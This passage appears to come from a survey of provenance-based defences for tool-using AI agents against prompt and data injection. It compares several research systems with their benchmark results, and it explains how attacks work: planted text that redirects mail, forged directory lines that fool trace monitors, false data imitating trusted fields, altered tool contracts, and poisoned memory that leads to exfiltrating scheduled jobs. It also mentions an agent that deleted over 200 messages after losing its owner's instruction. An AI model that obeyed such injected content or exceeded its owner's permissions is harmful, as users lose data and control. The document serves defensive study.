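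TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL.

TRUSTED is for constants that the agent's own software generates, and USER is for what the user typed. TOOL_OUTPUT is for structured results from internal tools. EXTERNAL is for web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services.

Every value *v* carries a tag with three parts, ⟨O(*v*), τ(*v*), B(*v*)⟩. O is the set of sources that contributed to the value, and τ is its trust level. B is the set of open obligations, meaning checks that still have to happen before the agent may use the value. A payment contract might, for example, require the user to confirm any new account number. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the tag

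⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩.

Combining values therefore never raises trust and never drops a source or an obligation.

Checking the set of sources catches cases that the trust level alone can miss. Suppose a tool reformats text from a web page. The result may count as TOOL_OUTPUT, a higher trust level than the page had, but the page remains in the set of sources, so a contract that forbids web pages as a source will still reject the value.

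For each argument, the contract states a minimum trust level τ_min, a set F of forbidden sources and a set R of required obligations. Just before the tool runs, PACT tests three conditions:

1. τ(*v*) ≥ τ_min
2. O(*v*) ∩ F = ∅
3. B(*v*) ∪ R ⊆ Discharged

The set Discharged contains the obligations that someone has already met. If any argument fails any condition, PACT blocks the call. The only exception is when a trusted procedure has issued a certificate, which exempts a value from one named condition, and only for named roles. The certified value keeps all its sources, and its trust cannot rise above the limit written in the certificate.

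### The honest and the redirected mail

Suppose the contract for the mail tool makes the recipient a target that needs at least USER trust and may not come from a web page. The body is content, for which EXTERNAL is enough. Neither has obligations. The two mails then compare as follows:

| Argument | Honest mail | Redirected mail |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | ⟨{address book}, USER, ∅⟩: passes | ⟨{web page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩: fails conditions 1 and 2 |
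| Body | ⟨{request, web page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩: passes | ⟨{request, web page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩: passes |
| Verdict | PACT allows the call | PACT blocks the call |

The honest mail passes only because the table gives the address book USER trust. By default, PACT would label an address book entry TOOL_OUTPUT, which is too low for a recipient, and would block the honest mail too. Fan and colleagues avoid the problem in their example by having the user type the full address. A developer who wants "mail it to Ruth" to work has to mark the address book as trusted or set up a certificate, perhaps based on the user's confirmation. The AgentDojo task in which Dora's address is on her website also needs a certificate, because the address is an EXTERNAL value in a target role.

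PACT would also miss the attack in which planted text leads the model to pick the wrong Ruth, because her address would be tagged as coming from the address book.

### The separation theorem

Fan and colleagues define a flat monitor, which gives one verdict on a whole call. It labels each tool high or low, and blocks a call if the tool's label is high and at least one argument's trust is below a fixed threshold. They prove that there is an environment where every flat monitor either blocks a legitimate call or admits an attack, while role-aware contracts allow all legitimate calls and block every attack.

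The proof uses the two mails. In both, the least trusted argument is EXTERNAL, so a flat monitor has to treat them alike. Blocking both stops legitimate work, and allowing both gives the attacker the summary. A contract with separate requirements for the recipient and the body can distinguish them.

The theorem assumes that tags never overstate trust or omit a source, that the contracts describe each argument's role correctly, and that certificates stay within their scope. It does not require software to be able to infer any of this. The theorem is an existence claim, but the environment it requires is quite ordinary.

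Fan and colleagues classify FIDES and CaMeL as systems that check whole calls, which is debatable. FIDES lets a trusted call carry an untrusted argument, and CaMeL tags individual values, so either could have a policy that treats the recipient and body differently. The theorem is a good argument for such policies, but it doesn't show that only PACT can have them.

Contracts can be written at four levels of detail. The coarsest requires every argument of a call to be TRUSTED. The second sets one threshold for all arguments of a tool, the third adds roles, and the fourth adds certificates. Each step can only reduce unnecessary blocking, and none admits a source to an authority-bearing argument if a coarser contract would have blocked it. A developer can therefore start with a crude contract for an unfamiliar tool and refine it later. In a test with correct tags, utility was 8.3% at the coarsest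 level, 58.3% at the second, and 100% at the two finest, while security was 100% at every level.

PACT's verdict on a call depends only on what has happened so far. The agent can therefore change its plan after reading something, which designs with a fixed plan do not allow.

### Results with supplied and inferred provenance

Fan and colleagues first supplied the correct roles and tags themselves. On 17 scenarios that mix trusted and untrusted arguments, PACT made no errors (figures in per cent):

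| Defence | Utility | Security |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| FIDES, simplified | 66.7 | 37.5 |
| CaMeL, simplified | 33.3 | 100.0 |
| PACT | 100.0 | 100.0 |

PACT was also correct on 50 more scenarios, 55 more attacks and 75 tests in which the agent replanned over up to 20 steps. These results show that the rule works as intended when its inputs are correct. They are weak evidence that PACT is better than the other two systems, because Fan and colleagues built the scenarios around the distinction PACT makes and tested reduced reimplementations of those systems.

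They then ran PACT on AgentDojo with software that inferred the roles and tags. Utility is for runs without attacks, and security is the share of the 27 injection tasks that failed (figures in per cent):

| Model | Utility: no defence | Utility: CaMeL | Utility: PACT | Security: no defence | Security: PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 92.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8 | 29.9 | 45.4 | 88.9 | 100.0 |
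| Qwen-max | 46.4 | 29.9 | 38.1 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 | 28.9 | 42.3 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 30.9 | 46.4 | 88.9 | 100.0 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the results for the last three models, which they call the strongest. With these models, PACT reached 100% security and 38.1% to 46.4% utility, 8 to 16 percentage points more utility than CaMeL at the same level of security. For the first two models, they report PACT's security as 96.3% in the text but 100% in the table, a difference of one injection task out of 27.

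The security figures are limited evidence for PACT, because 24 to 26 of the 27 injections failed without any defence, leaving only one to three for it to stop. No successes in 27 tries would also be compatible with a true attack success rate of around 10%. The gain in utility over CaMeL is better supported, since it appears with all five models.

The three strongest models completed only 46.4% to 59.8% of the tasks in the second test with no defence, so PACT does not account for much of the gap between 100% utility in the first test and about 40% in the second. PACT itself lowered utility by 4 to 13 percentage points, which is the part of the gap that better roles and tags could recover.

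Assigning roles separately from origins gave PACT a better balance of security and utility on AgentDojo. Requiring USER trust for every argument gave 100% security but only 14.4% utility. Accepting EXTERNAL for every argument raised utility to 18.6% but lowered security to 92.6%. With roles, PACT had the same 18.6% utility and 96.3% security. In a separate test with correct tags, dropping the record of sources across steps cut security from 100% to 80%.

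### How PACT infers roles and origins

PACT drafts contracts from tool names, argument names, types and descriptions. For each value in a call, it then works through the following steps until one of them applies:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user typed or a trusted constant, it gets that tag.
2. If it exactly matches a field in an earlier tool result, it gets the field's tag.
3. If it is a recognisable transformation of known values, PACT merges their tags.
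4. If its origin is unclear and its role is authority-bearing, it gets a low trust level.
5. Otherwise a language model classifies its origin, and PACT assumes low trust if the model is unsure.

On 20 real tools, this procedure got 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins right. If the two kinds of error were independent, it would get both the role and the origin right for only about 67% of arguments. Fan and colleagues design the procedure to err on the side of blocking, so many of its mistakes make the agent less useful without making it less secure.

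Ordinary code still makes the final comparison, in well under a millisecond. But some of the tags it compares come from a language model that has read the text in question, so PACT as deployed is not purely a deterministic check. Step 4 keeps that model away from arguments with authority-bearing roles, but this protection depends on the contract assigning the right roles. If the contract lists a recipient field as content, the field could reach the model in step 5, and it would need little trust to pass anyway.

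Fan and colleagues simulated this kind of error. When they made half of all roles wrong at random, security was still 88.0% and utility 72.0%. When they labelled every target as content, security fell to 40.0%. Random mistakes therefore do much less harm than a systematic one, such as a rule that misclassifies a common argument name.

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports similar trouble with a different method, which missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing roles on 150 arguments from six third-party connectors. Contracts that a person has checked seem much safer for consequential tools, and they can be quick to set up. Fan and colleagues spent 75 minutes setting up contracts for a week-long trial with 15 tools, in which PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls.

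Fan and colleagues worry most about giving a tool's output too much trust. This could happen with the address book. If the mail program saves every sender as a contact, a stranger can add an entry by writing to the user, and USER trust would let that entry fill the recipient field.

### Permitted source, unrequested value

An argument can also be wrong even though its provenance tag is correct. Ameur and colleagues describe a user who asks her agent to send a report to her manager. The agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address by mistake. The directory is a permitted source of recipients, so a provenance check accepts the address.

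They built 50 such cases, covering recipients, endpoints, file paths and meeting participants. Both a check on provenance alone and their approximation of a provenance check on each argument let all 50 through. They did not run PACT itself, but its three conditions would catch these errors only if the contract excluded the directory altogether.

The researchers' own system, IntentFlow, compares each authority-bearing value with what the user authorised. It blocked all 50 attacks and none of the 50 legitimate tasks. However, the researchers supplied the list of authorised values for each task, so the result doesn't show that software could extract that list from an English request. A stricter check, which accepts only values that appear word for word in the request, also stopped every attack. But it rejected 16 of the 50 legitimate tasks because users had written phrases such as "my manager"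 instead of the exact values.

### Agent-Sentry

Agent-Sentry gets its record of origins from the agent itself. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) first published *Agent-Sentry* in March 2026 and later revised it substantially. In the revised version, the agent's model lists the sources of every argument and labels its value as copied, derived or generated.

Agent-Sentry turns the reports into a graph, with one node for the user's request and one for each tool call. If call *c*ᵢ takes the argument *a* from the result of call *c*ⱼ, an arrow labelled *a* runs from *c*ⱼ to *c*ᵢ. In the legitimate email, the arrow labelled "recipient" starts at the address-book lookup. In the redirected email, it starts at the call that read the page. Agent-Sentry classifies a source that matches no node as unknown and treats it as hostile.

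Three layers then assess each call that has an outside effect:

- **A structural classifier** works on features of the graph. One feature counts the sensitive arguments that come from untrusted sources. The body of a mail counts as sensitive, so this number is 1 for the honest mail and 2 for the redirected one. Another measures how many untrusted results a value passed through in a row.
- **An allowlist** compares sensitive values with those in earlier legitimate runs and takes their source into account.
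- **An LLM judge** decides the calls that remain ambiguous.

Sequeira and colleagues built two versions of the classifier. One is a machine-learning model (XGBoost) with 17 features, and the other combines 11 hand-written detectors into rules. Both learn from recorded runs, some legitimate and some attacked. They search retrieved text for exact copies of a value without interpreting the text, so they can't follow instructions planted in it.

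The judge lacks this protection. In the first version it received only the user's request, the calls so far and the proposed action. In the revised version it also reads excerpts from the untrusted text, with a warning to treat them as data. The judge receives 3.1% of decisions with XGBoost and 31.0% with the hand-written detectors.

Sequeira and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections. They generated the larger one themselves, with prompts that usually name at least one sensitive value. The smaller one comes from the original tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn. For comparison, they included CaMeL and Progent, a system in which developers write rules for each tool (figures in per cent):

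| System | Own collection: utility | Own collection: attacks blocked | AgentDojo and AgentDyn: utility | AgentDojo and AgentDyn: attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, XGBoost | 96.4 | 96.8 | 69.1 | 91.2 |
| Agent-Sentry, hand-written detectors | 89.3 | 95.3 | 87.1 | 93.2 |
| Progent | 69.2 | 97.7 | 93.7 | 88.4 |
| CaMeL | – | – | 31.0 | 99.3 |

All the recorded attacks had succeeded against an undefended agent, so the block rates are not directly comparable with attack success rates over all attempts. XGBoost's utility falls partly because the second collection has only 126 legitimate runs to learn from.

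The judge alone scored 98.0% on utility and blocked 95.4% of attacks in the first collection, about as good as the full system. With an untuned prompt, the same model scored only 82.0% on utility and blocked 75.5% of attacks. The graph therefore adds little accuracy over a well-tuned judge, but it makes the system faster and much less dependent on the prompt, and it exposes the judge to fewer planted instructions.

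### The trace an injection leaves

Sequeira and colleagues argue that an injection leaves a recognizable structure in the graph, such as a sensitive argument that came from an untrusted source and that the user never mentioned. The attacker chooses the wording but not the route by which the value reaches the agent. They report block rates between 90.8% and 92.3% for three phrasings of the injections. This is good evidence that the wording hardly matters, but none of the three phrasings was designed to change the graph.

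A legitimate task can produce the same provenance pattern as an attack. When a user asks her agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number comes from an untrusted source and she never typed it. Sequeira and colleagues name such delegated tasks as one reason for the lower utility on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In their first version, which used a coarser graph, 61.6% of the banking runs and 70.1% of the Slack runs followed paths that occurred in both legitimate and attacked runs, even after it had learned from every recorded run.

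Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, isolated this effect in a related kind of guardrail, which scores an action by how strongly each part of the context supports it. They built 24 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same authorised action, such as a transfer to Alice, but in one the user gave a required value, such as the account number, and in the other a legitimate tool supplied it. The score made the case with the tool-supplied value look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, with both of the models used to compute it. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. The score still contained evidence of attacks, but it did not show who had authorised what.

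An argument with a suspicious origin is common and useful evidence of an injection, but an injected action does not have to contain one. If planted text leads the agent to send a second mail to someone whose address the user typed, the recipient comes from the user's request. Agent-Sentry also records the order of calls, so the extra call may still look unusual. An attack that keeps to a familiar order and plausible sources would look normal, and Sequeira and colleagues accept that such mimicry could succeed.

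The graph may miss an attack that the true flow of data would reveal, because the agent that reports the sources is the one the attacker is trying to mislead. Sequeira and colleagues warn the judge about a known pattern in which an agent follows an instruction it has read and then credits the value to the user's request. In the redirected mail, the "recipient" arrow would then start at the request instead of the page, and the call would look as if the user had typed the attacker's address.

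Agent-Sentry guards against this by checking the reports against the text. If the agent reports copying a value from the request, code checks that the value appears there and also searches earlier untrusted results for it. These searches work well for addresses and account numbers that the agent copies unchanged. They are less reliable when the agent reports deriving a value, since there may be no exact copy to find. Sequeira and colleagues say the checks reduce but do not remove the dependence on self-reporting, and they suggest using a separate model to track provenance.

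*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, which makes this decision without relying on a model's account of sources. A planner receives only the user's request and the list of tools, and specifies which tool may supply each security-critical argument. When the agent makes a call, a checker looks for each of these arguments in the raw output of the tool the planner specified. For the mail to Ruth, the planner would specify the address book. The attacker's address is not in it, so the check would fail whatever the agent reports. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1% and completed 76% of tasks.

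This method can also handle Dora's invitation, because the planner can name her website as the source of the address. But anyone who can edit that site could replace her address, and the check would still pass. AuthGraph is not meant to stop attacks of this kind, in which the authorised source itself is false.

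## How provenance records go missing or are forged

FIDES, PACT and AuthGraph all rely on a record of where text or values came from. The harness can write that record incorrectly, and the record can lose its connection to the text when a model paraphrases. Attackers can forge entries, and errors can build up in the memory of an agent that runs for weeks.

### Labels that are wrong from the start

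Most label systems trust everything the user enters, but people often paste in text that someone else wrote. Suppose a user pastes an email into the chat and asks her agent to answer it, and the email gives an attacker's address for replies. PACT would find an exact match for the address in the user's message and tag it USER, which is enough trust for a recipient. An interface could record pasted text as a separate source, but users also paste addresses from their own notes, so treating all pasted text as untrusted would block legitimate mail.

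A file's location can also mislead about where the file came from. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) examined the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer. Under a non-default setting, a session that serves a group chat can write to the folder from which the owner's session loads skills (instructions and code that extend the agent). OpenClaw keeps no enforceable record of who caused a skill to exist, so a skill that a stranger asked for looks like one the owner wanted. Maloyan and Namiot confirmed in the code that this is possible but did not test how readily a model would write a harmful skill.

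One proposal is to tag each input with its channel, its sender and the sender's device. The agent's owner then decides which combinations of sender and device to trust. Trusting a whole channel would be too coarse, because strangers can write in a group chat that the owner uses every day.

Some values arrive without a label, so the system needs a default. If the default is "trusted", any value with a missing label can get past the policy. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found an error of this kind in CaMeL, the system that tracks values through a fixed program. When CaMeL's quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the normal mode dropped the label, so the value got past policies meant to stop untrusted data. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. Maloyan and Namiot's design treats unlabelled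 items as untrusted, so a missing label leads to a refusal. The refusal is annoying, but the user will notice it, whereas a bypass may go unnoticed.

### Influence that leaves no copy

Searching for exact copies of a text fails when a model paraphrases it, translates it, or acts on it without repeating any of it. Labelling everything the model writes avoids this problem but soon marks all of its output as untrusted.

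Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint to recover such influence after a run has ended. It turns the agent's log into a graph of tool calls and saves the source labels along with anything the agent stores, so that the labels return when the agent retrieves it. For each consequential call, NeuroTaint then compares the arguments with every untrusted source that could have reached them. It applies four tests, starting with the cheapest:

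1. It adds a random marker to text from untrusted sources and searches the arguments for that marker.
2. It measures shared wording as |LCS(*s*, *a*)| / min(|*s*|, |*a*|), where LCS is the longest common subsequence of the source *s* and the argument *a*. A value of 0.15 is usually enough to raise an alarm.
3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and measures how similar the vectors are.
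4. It repeats the comparison with short pieces of the source, because one planted sentence hardly changes the vector of a long page.

If all four tests find nothing, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. In the earlier example, the agent mails a fixed sentence to Ruth only if a web page reports a cancelled event. NeuroTaint replaces the page in the log with a neutral placeholder and has a language model predict whether the agent would still have sent the mail. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports that the page influenced the call. The model assigns a confidence score to its own prediction. It also reads the original history, so planted text could mislead it too.

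Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted text is meant to influence the call in half of them. The table shows how many of those 200 flows each system detected, grouped by the evidence needed to find them:

| Evidence | Scenarios | NeuroTaint (%) | FIDES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied marker | 15 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
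| Similar meaning | 85 | 88.2 | 47.1 |
| Similarity to one part of a long source | 15 | 100.0 | 40.0 |
| Counterfactual question | 40 | 92.5 | 42.5 |

Overall, NeuroTaint detected 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. Most of its 13 misses involved repeated paraphrasing or delayed retrieval from memory. Most of its 16 false alarms came from outputs that shared a topic with the source or contained facts the model could have produced without it.

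The comparison with FIDES is weak evidence. FIDES enforces labels and does not try to determine whether a particular text influenced a particular call. It also raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, and the two systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks.

As with injection classifiers, most of NeuroTaint's alarms would be false if real influence were rare. At its error rates, about 11% of alarms would be correct if one call in 100 were truly influenced. A correct alarm doesn't necessarily indicate harm, since a legitimate summary of a web page is also influenced by the page. Cai and colleagues leave it to the user or a second model to decide whether the influence is harmful. The audit adds an average of 0.25 seconds per run, but it happens after the run, so it can help explain a redirected email but can't stop it.

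### Forged entries in the trace

Some checks work on the whole history of a run, called its trace. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well such checks perform, using only runs that other researchers had recorded. They converted each run into a list of events and fed the list to MonPoly, an existing program that checks such lists against rules about what must have happened earlier.

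They wrote five general rules, which cover deleting things, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. Each requires an earlier approval. The rule for deletion, for example, is

for every *a*: destructive(*a*) → at some earlier time, approved(*a*).

The results were as follows:

| Recorded runs | Runs flagged | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1 |
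| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8 |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3 |

STAC is a collection of attacks in which tool calls that look ordinary together cause harm. On AgentDojo, the alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, usually one call earlier.

The rules flag so many legitimate runs because of a limitation in the test data. Each AgentDojo run has only one message from the user, so the user never gets a chance to approve an action, and the rules flag every risky type of action. In the banking environment, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of legitimate runs. By contrast, in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents talk with a simulated customer, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations contained the customer's permission before the agent changed anything.

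Some of the few approvals in the other records were not real. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by words in tool names. In one STAC attack, the agent called a confirmation tool and then deleted something. The rule raised no alarm because it counted the agent's own call as an approval. An early version also counted some Slack tools as approvals because "Slack" contains "ack", short for "acknowledge". Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

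Kekatos and colleagues then tried rules that use provenance. Take two runs in which an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the payee's account number appears in the past transactions, while in the attack it appears only in the text of an email. The new banking rule flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in a sender or recipient field. A similar rule for the office workspace covers recipients of mail (figures in per cent):

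| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Legitimate runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any unapproved transfer | 79.2 | 44.0 |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0 | 24.0 |
| Workspace: any unapproved export | 42.5 | 15.2 |
| Workspace: mail to an unknown recipient | 39.2 | 10.9 |

These figures come from only 25 legitimate banking runs and 46 legitimate workspace runs, but the improvement held across many models. In 700 legitimate banking runs, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

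An attacker can write text that looks like a sender or recipient field. The researchers added one line naming the attacker's account or address to each run that the provenance rules had flagged. When the line was formatted like a directory entry, the rules accepted the attacker as known in 94.0% of 403 banking runs and 99.0% of 203 workspace runs. A quoted or forwarded entry worked equally well, but an ordinary sentence never worked. The attack doesn't require fooling the model, because the monitor itself searches the trace for text in a certain format and does not check how the text got there.

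To prevent this, they changed the rule so that a value counts as known only if it came in the response to a lookup the agent made. In the example with Ruth, the harness sends the request to the address book and receives the response, so it can pair the two without interpreting any text. A planted line may look exactly like an address-book entry, but it did not arrive in the response to that request. With this rule, none of the planted lines worked. The new rule otherwise flagged the same attacks and legitimate runs as the old one, so a test without an attacker would have shown no difference.

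Kekatos and colleagues claim this result only for the attacks they tested. An attacker who can forge a lookup or take control of the tool that answers it could still succeed. A genuine lookup can also return a stranger's data, such as the account number of someone who sent the user a tiny payment. The researchers suggest further conditions, such as requiring that a contact existed before the session and that an approval names the exact payee and amount, but they could not test these because the recorded runs lack the necessary information.

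### False data in place of false instructions

A model can misread a record that the harness has stored correctly. In an attack that Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, the attacker's text imitates trusted data, such as the sender of an email, the author of a comment or the result of an earlier tool call. The text need not contain any instruction. For example, a stranger's email could include text that looks like a second email, sent by Ruth, with a new address for her. The mail program has recorded one email from the stranger, but the model may read it as two and use the new address while doing what the user asked.

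Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on six products:

| Class of agent | Products | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web agents | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | The agent clicked a button that the attacker had chosen, such as one that buys a product |
| Coding agents | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent ran a stranger's command as if a project maintainer had recommended it |
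| Coding agents | The same three | The agent accepted a malicious code change without reading the real code |

The paper reports no success rates for these products. Asking the user for confirmation did not solve the problem. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but did not specify which button, and the coding agents justified their requests with the false information they had just read. ChatGPT Atlas, another web agent, resisted the attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict.

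In separate tests of six models from late 2025, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when the data was in JSON, a common format for tool results. On web pages the rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Models also accepted inexact imitations of the symbols that an ordinary parser would reject, so removing only the correct symbols from untrusted text is not enough. A filter that removed many more symbols stopped most attacks but also damaged legitimate content such as web addresses and file paths.

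Choi and colleagues also added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent based on GPT-5.2:

| Defence | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for incoming text | 50.0 |
| AlignmentCheck, a model that compares actions with the task | 45.4 |
| IsolateGPT, which makes a plan before acting | 40.7 |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7 |
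| CaMeL without policies | 25.0 |
| CaMeL, normal mode | 23.1 |
| Progent | 22.2 |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0.0 |

Planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases under any of these conditions, and in 0.2% with no added defence. A low success rate for planted instructions therefore provides little information about this threat. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks because the agent was still working on the user's task. It flagged the other 14 for human review but identified the false data as the cause in only one.

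CaMeL's strict mode also tracks implicit flows and stopped every attack, because a value's label does not depend on how a model reads the value. But the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. With random suffixes, it completed 83.3%. The suffixes prevented attacks that had to imitate a particular field, but not attacks that added a false item to a list the agent then counted or added up.

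### Forged descriptions of tools

Some checks also rely on declarations about the tools themselves. Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG) hides dangerous tools from an agent until it needs them. It reads each tool's contract, which states what the tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker alters these contracts, for instance through a third-party plug-in.

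RACG first searches for the shortest sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal, then checks whether the next tool is too risky to show the agent without authorisation. Suppose the user wants only a summary of an email. An attacker who relabels the mail-sending tool as harmless gains nothing, because sending mail does not help to produce a summary and RACG never considers the tool. But if the tool's contract also falsely states that it produces the summary by itself, it becomes the shortest route to the goal. Because its risk label has been lowered too, RACG shows it to the agent, and an agent that has read planted instructions can then use it.

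The declared effects therefore matter more than the risk label, and false ones are probably a concern for other systems too. PACT, for example, drafts its contracts partly from tool descriptions, so a false description might lead it to treat a recipient as ordinary content.

Iyer and Babu's defence, ContractGuard, has three checks:

1. It rejects contracts that no trusted party has signed.
2. It compares each remaining contract with a trusted reference copy and restores any field that differs.
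3. It compares what a tool does when it runs with what its contract declares, and discards any undeclared effect.

Each check stops attacks that get past the ones before it. A trusted signer can still sign a contract with excessive claims, and a tool with an accurate contract can still misbehave when it runs. With all three checks in place, no attack succeeded in a simulation that tried every alteration Iyer and Babu had modelled. The simulated agent obeyed every planted instruction whose tool it could see, so the result does not depend on a model rejecting such instructions. They also confirmed the result with six current models.

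The guarantee depends on the reference copy being correct and on the attacker being unable to change it. This is a reasonable assumption for a company's own tools, but for a newly installed plug-in, a person first has to establish what it really does.

### Permissions that appear in memory

An agent's records can also go wrong without an attacker. Agents that run for a long time condense their history into notes, which include what people have allowed and forbidden. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) mention an email agent that lost an instruction from its owner while condensing its context. The owner had told it to ask before acting, but it then deleted over 200 messages it was only supposed to review.

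The EAL-Bench benchmark tests how well a model's notes preserve permissions. In one case, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000. A later message limits this to lunches. The company's purchasing system then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", a category that doesn't give anyone permission to order. The model that maintains the notes adds refreshments to the buyer's permission anyway. When someone later requests $6,000 of reception refreshments, a second model consults the notes and places the order.

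Cerruti and colleagues measure the two stages separately. Let *F* mean that the notes wrongly permit an unauthorised request, and *G* that the agent carries it out. Then

P(*F* and *G*) = P(*F*) · P(*G* | *F*).

When the notes were structured records that a model updated step by step, P(*F*) reached 45.4% in finance, the worst of three domains. P(*G* | *F*) was 99.0%. When the researchers replaced the faulty notes with correct ones, the agent carried out only one of 390 unauthorised requests. The acting model was therefore following its notes. Replacing it with another model made almost no difference.

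The way a model writes the notes matters much more. These averages cover seven note-writing models and all three domains:

| How the model writes the notes | Unauthorised requests carried out (%) | Legitimate requests carried out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, from the full history | 1.3 | 97.4 |
| Free text, step by step | 14.9 | 90.2 |
| Structured records, from the full history | 0.8 | 95.9 |
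| Structured records, step by step | 27.7 | 94.5 |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the full history every three steps | 4.3 | 96.0 |

A model that updates notes step by step no longer has the original messages, so it carries its mistakes forward. In procurement and finance, it mostly treated restatements of a permission as new permissions. In cybersecurity, it mostly failed to save legitimate changes, which left old permissions in force. Rebuilding the notes helps with both problems, but it uses up to three times as many input tokens and its benefit can disappear quickly. In one procurement test, the agent carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

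An agent's own log can become a source of false permission. In one experiment, researchers added a line about each of the agent's decisions to the history and had the model update its notes. The model created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own lines, compared with four in a control group that received neutral updates. This raised the rate of unauthorised actions by less than three percentage points. It had a larger effect on legitimate requests, which the agent carried out at a rate 14.3 percentage points lower than the control group after three rounds.

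Checking the sources of these records reduces unauthorised actions but also prevents many legitimate ones. One filter kept a permission only if every source it cited was someone entitled to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the filter deleted valid permissions that cited a colleague without that authority. The notes still wrongly permitted 5.4% of unauthorised requests. In those cases the right person had granted a permission, but the notes misstated what it covered or whether it was still valid. The histories in EAL-Bench are synthetic, so these rates may not apply to real offices.

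### Attacks that wait in storage

An attacker can also exploit an agent's memory. Maloyan and Namiot describe a stranger's email that recommends a daily health check and contains a web address. The agent saves a summary of the email in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that sends data to the stranger's address. The job then runs without further action by the attacker, the owner or the model. Because the owner did make the request, it would pass a check on who made it.

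In a small test, a model received the stored note inside markers that identified it as untrusted, along with OpenClaw's own security warning. The model still proposed the attacker's job in 19 of 20 trials, and in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. The test covered only one scenario and one unnamed model, but it shows that a provenance label in the model's context may not be enough to prevent this.

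Maloyan and Namiot therefore place a gate outside the model. Each stored item keeps the tags of all the sources that contributed to it, and so does the text of every tool call. Let Π(*α*) be the set of sources behind an action *α*, and let T be the set of trusted sources. If the origin of every contributing item is on record, the gate allows a consequential action when

Π(*α*) ⊆ T, or the owner has approved exactly this action.

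An approval applies to a fingerprint that a program computes from the action's type, inputs, arguments, target and device. An approval for one scheduled job therefore cannot authorise a similar job with a different address. Each approval also expires after a time and works only once.

The researchers prove that every action passing the gate meets this condition. Their theorem assumes seven invariants:

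1. Every read or write of an item passes through one of ten control points.
2. Only the program that receives an input can set its source tag, and it uses an authenticated identity.
3. The system can list everything that may have influenced an action, and refuses the action if it can't.
4. Approvals arrive over a separate, hardware-protected channel to which the model cannot write.
5. Each approval carries proof of who issued it, which the system verifies itself.
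6. The system keeps a permanent record of used approvals, so that nobody can use one twice.
7. Different actions do not produce the same fingerprint, and the same action always produces the same one.

The first and third are probably the hardest to satisfy, since a single plug-in that writes files directly would bypass the gate. Maloyan and Namiot recommend running the agent in a sandbox for this reason. So far, their software implements five of the ten control points, for the path that creates scheduled jobs. It passes 42 tests, but Maloyan and Namiot have not yet measured how many attacks it stops or how much legitimate work it interrupts.

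The gate could interrupt the owner often because, like a single label for the whole context, it would require her approval for every mail after one untrusted read. The theorem also holds if she approves mails without reading them. If she pastes in a stranger's text and the system tags pasted text as hers, the gate would let it through.

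## Rules that say which actions are authorised

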